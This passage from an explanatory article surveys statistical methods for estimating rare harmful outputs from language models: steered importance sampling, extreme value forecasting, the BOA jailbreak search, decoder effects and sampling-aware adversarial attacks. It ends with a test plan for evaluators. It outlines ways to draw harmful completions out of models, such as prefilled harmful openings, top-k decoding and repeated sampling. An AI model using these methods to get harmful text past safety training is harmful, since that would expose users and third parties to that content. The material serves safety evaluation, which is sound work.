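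The ideal proposal would write only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the steering strength, mixing share and switching point that come closest to it. They draw samples under many random settings and choose the setting that minimizes

−average of [weight × h × log Q(y)]

This is the cross-entropy method. It can score every candidate setting on the same samples, so the search needs no new responses for each one. They used a tenth of the requests for this step and then kept one proposal per target for all the requests.

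On harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the proposal usually agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples of the target. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 samples. It also worked on two other failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, and helped most where these were rarest.

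The saving is far smaller than the 900-fold saving in the example because real weights vary. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 5% at each token, in random directions, a typical weight is off by a factor of about 2 after 200 tokens and about 34 after 5,000. This could be a serious problem for models that write long reasoning before they answer, a case Angell and colleagues left for future work.

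### Where importance sampling fails

Importance sampling can underestimate harm if the proposal distribution rarely produces one kind of harmful response. Suppose a target model gives harmful instructions plainly with probability 0.0001 and inside a story with probability 0.0002. The proposal produces the plain version half the time but the story only once in 10,000 responses. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, no harmful story appears and the estimate is about 0.0001, a third of the true value of 0.0003. In most of the other runs, one story appears with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.004.

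The estimator is unbiased, as Angell and colleagues say, because its average over all runs is still correct. But a tester usually does only one run, and the estimate from that run will probably look stable and be too low. Using several proposals built in different ways would make this less likely.

The lowest estimates are also impossible to check. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4. Plain sampling would need 200 billion responses on average to find one example. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero, probably because none of the proposal's samples was harmful. The true probability can't be zero, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Such low estimates suggest that this proposal found little harm, but they are weaker evidence that little harm exists.

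The main validation leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful responses, which are the ones where a tester most needs another method. Plain sampling is imprecise even when it finds some harmful responses. Ten in 10,000 give an estimated probability of 0.001, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

Steering also requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only prefilling and token probabilities, but some companies have withdrawn prefilling.

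In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal. Their method regularly moves more of the sampling budget to openings that seem likely to lead to harm. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling, on both small and large models.

This method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If one response in 100 reaches some halfway stage, and one in 100 of those ends in harm, a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each rate. Multiplying the two gives an overall probability of 1 in 10,000. The method doesn't need an unsafe model, but the tester must be able to restart the model being tested from a chosen opening. It could also miss harm that follows an innocent-looking start.

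### From one request to many

These estimates apply to one wording of one request. A deployed model receives a wide range of requests, so testers also need to know how the probability of a harmful output varies between them.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem. They drew random inputs, let a model choose the next token greedily, and estimated how often it chose a given token. The models had one to four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true values, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

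One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the token. Another splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, and counts how many combinations produce the token, so it never needs to find an input that does. Wu and Hilton illustrate the advantage with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

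Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but they first calibrated every method using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods on the same benchmark without this calibration. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

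They conclude that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. An overestimate may be preferable if missing a catastrophic failure is much worse than a false alarm. All of this concerns single tokens from tiny models, so it is better evidence about the estimators than about the safety of any chatbot.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate the probability p of the behaviour for each test request, then extrapolate from the ten highest values using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. The theory suggests that −log p for the worst request falls by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

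| Requests | Highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | about 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 0.017 (forecast) |

In this invented example, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, or two-thirds of its earlier value. The forecast multiplies by two-thirds twice more, giving about 2.7 and then 1.8.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a substitute for the full probability of harm. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a telling keyword, and its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

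The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, an assumption that would fail if users changed their approach after seeing refusals. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, far less than the increase from a typical test to billions of requests.

Angell and colleagues use their estimates for a simpler forecast. If a share F of test requests has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a harm probability above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99 and n = 100, that is 63%. But if no test request exceeds τ, the formula gives zero for any n, so forecasting beyond the observed range requires extreme value theory.

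Their forecasts matched the results on the held-out rewordings, but the test was easy. They randomly divided their rewordings of the harmful requests into two groups, so almost every request had versions in both. Holding out whole requests, or whole categories of harm, would better test forecasts for unseen requests.

### Searching for a single harmful response

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, ask whether a model can produce any harmful response whose probability is above a threshold. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem. A response becomes less probable as it gets longer, so the threshold depends on length. In most of their tests, the threshold was one ten-thousandth of the average probability of a response of the same length. Their system, BOA, first takes a few ordinary samples and then searches the tree of possible responses, starting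 with the branches that seem most likely to lead to a harmful response.

They describe this threshold as covering harmful responses that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but it applies to each exact wording separately, not to the combined probability of all wordings. Suppose a typical response has probability 10⁻²⁰, so the threshold is 10⁻²⁴. If a harmful answer had 10²¹ possible wordings, each with probability 10⁻²⁵, their total probability would be 0.0001, but none would reach the threshold. A search that finds nothing above the threshold therefore does not set an upper bound on the total probability of a harmful response.

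Many searches also ran out of time. These are the results for 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes for each:

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a harmful response | 31 | 17 |
| Reached the time limit | 89 | 53 |
| Finished without finding one | 8 | 58 |

For the 8B model, the BOA search ruled out a harmful response above the threshold for only eight requests. It found harmful responses for 24.2% of requests, compared with 11.7% for plain sampling with the same number of tokens.

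The search results on Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the decoder. With top-k sampling, BOA found harmful responses to more than 90% of the requests, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. If a refusing token has probability 0.99, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, whereas top-k at 5 also keeps the next four, however improbable they are. Success under top-p therefore shows that training has not concentrated enough probability on refusing, while success under top-k shows that harmful alternatives still rank near the top. An ordinary sampler might rarely choose those alternatives, so the 90% figure measures whether harmful responses remain available, not how often users would see them.

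Lin, Suri and colleagues also identified 30 requests for which the search failed under the model's default settings but succeeded under the alternatives. They suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default decoder, but truncation could explain much of the difference without overfitting. Suppose a refusal has probability 0.8 and a harmful opening 0.2. At the default temperature of 0.6, the refusal's probability rises to 0.91, so the default top-p of 0.9 removes the harmful opening. At temperature 1, both remain. Some of the default searches may also have needed more time.

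Latent adversarial training held up much better. It disturbs a model's activations during training to provoke harmful behaviour, and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. BOA found no harmful responses from a model trained this way under its default decoder, and found them for only 2.3% of requests with top-k at 5. This is promising evidence that training can affect the alternatives as well as the most likely response. A fuller test would also check whether the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would do just as well.

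### Repeated sampling in robustness tests

Tests with adversarial prompts often sample only one response per prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this misses. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which one standard attack succeeded.

| Model | One response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
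| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B with recovery training | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when one response is sampled, but less safe when 50 are. Two defended models, one trained with circuit breakers and the other to recover from harmful openings, look almost equally safe with one response, but the recovery-trained model is far more vulnerable with 50. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal representations when it starts to write harmful text. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the recovery-trained model learned to recover only from the kind of harmful opening in its training data, which came from a single fine-tuned model.

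The harm scores usually fell into two or three groups: refusals, compliant answers of little use, and harmful answers. The most effective attack mainly reduced refusals and hardly changed how harmful the compliant answers were. It therefore seems to have raised the chance of complying without much affecting what the model said once it complied, which is the distinction between models A and B.

Beyer and colleagues also varied the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B without any adversarial text. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 1,000 samples peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply at higher settings, where the text became incoherent. A test can therefore concentrate on moderate temperatures, although the peak may be elsewhere for other models.

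### A test plan

No single test covers the greedy response, the harm probability and the continuations after a bad opening. A reasonable plan would combine seven:

| Test | What a good result would establish | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy response | The model refuses on its greedy path | How much probability lies on other paths |
| Harm probability under a range of temperature, top-p and top-k settings | Harm is rarer than a stated bound under those decoders | Whether the model recovers after a harmful opening |
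| Recovery after harmful openings of different lengths | The model usually turns back from those openings | How often it would write such an opening itself |
| Ranks of harmful tokens after those openings | Harmful continuations are no longer among the leading alternatives | How probable the remaining ones are |
| KL divergence along fixed texts | Where training changed the next-token probabilities | Whether the change made the model safer |
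| Paraphrases | The result does not depend on one wording | Resistance to someone who adapts the wording |
| Held-out kinds of harm | Safety training generalized beyond its examples | Safety on kinds of harm that nobody tested |

The fixed texts should include harmful answers, refusals and harmless answers, so that testers don't mistake a general change of style for a change in safety. The harmful openings should come from several models, and some should start in the middle of a refusal. Testers should also use a judge that was not used in training, and measure refusals of harmless requests.

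Testing every combination of 300 requests, ten wordings per request and six decoders, with 1,000 responses each, would take 18 million responses. A tester can reduce this number by first taking about 100 responses per wording and then concentrating on the cases that are still uncertain. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose those cases, using early results and similarities between prompts to rank them.

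The tester should repeat each measurement on the base model. Suppose models A and B both came from a base model that complies 70% of the time and then continues harmfully 90% of the time:

| | Chance of complying | Harm after complying | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

Training made harm 700 times rarer in model A, entirely by changing the opening. In model B, it made complying openings 700 times rarer and harm after such an opening 18 times rarer, so harm became 12,600 times rarer overall. On a logarithmic scale, about 31% of B's improvement came from the continuation, and none of A's did. Reporting this share would show how deep the change goes more directly than a divergence curve does.

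A real model's response has no clear point where the opening ends, so the tester should repeat the calculation at several depths. The base model's continuations also have to start from the same openings as the aligned model's. If the developer has a version with assistant training but no safety training, it is a better comparison than the base model because it isolates the effect of safety training.

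### What outsiders can test

The tests available to an outside researcher depend on the access that the developer provides:

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Responses only | Harm probability under the company's settings, paraphrases, held-out harms |
| Adjustable decoding | Greedy response, harm probability under other settings |
| Prefilling | Recovery after chosen openings |
| Token probabilities | Ranks of harmful tokens, probabilities of chosen continuations |
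| Weights of the aligned model | Steered importance sampling and all of the tests above |
| Weights of the base model as well | Divergence curves and the size of the reduction |

Prefilling and token probabilities work best together, because a researcher has to supply a harmful opening to see the token ranks that follow it. Many services return only a few of the most probable tokens, which would be enough to check whether a harmful token is among them but not to calculate a full KL divergence.

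A researcher who has only the responses can still usefully test how often users receive harmful text under the company's chosen settings. But filters may have blocked some responses, so a clean result could come from the filter and be weak evidence about the model's own distribution. The researcher would also need a very large number of samples to tell models A and B apart.

Developers can run all of these tests. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to produce specific harmful outputs. Outsiders could not have made that comparison, because Anthropic has not released the weights.

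A developer could report such results in a system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, without releasing weights or harmful text. For readers to interpret a claim that a model gave no harmful responses, the card would need to state:

- how many requests the developer tested, and how many responses it took to each;
- the decoding settings, and whether filters were on;
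- the judge's error rates, and whether people checked the flagged responses;
- the same measurements for the base model, with and without harmful openings.

The number of responses sampled per request matters most for measuring rare outputs. If a model gives no harmful responses to 1,000 requests, sampled once each, its average probability of a harmful response is probably below about 0.003. A model with a 0.0001 probability of responding harmfully to each request would pass that test about 90% of the time.
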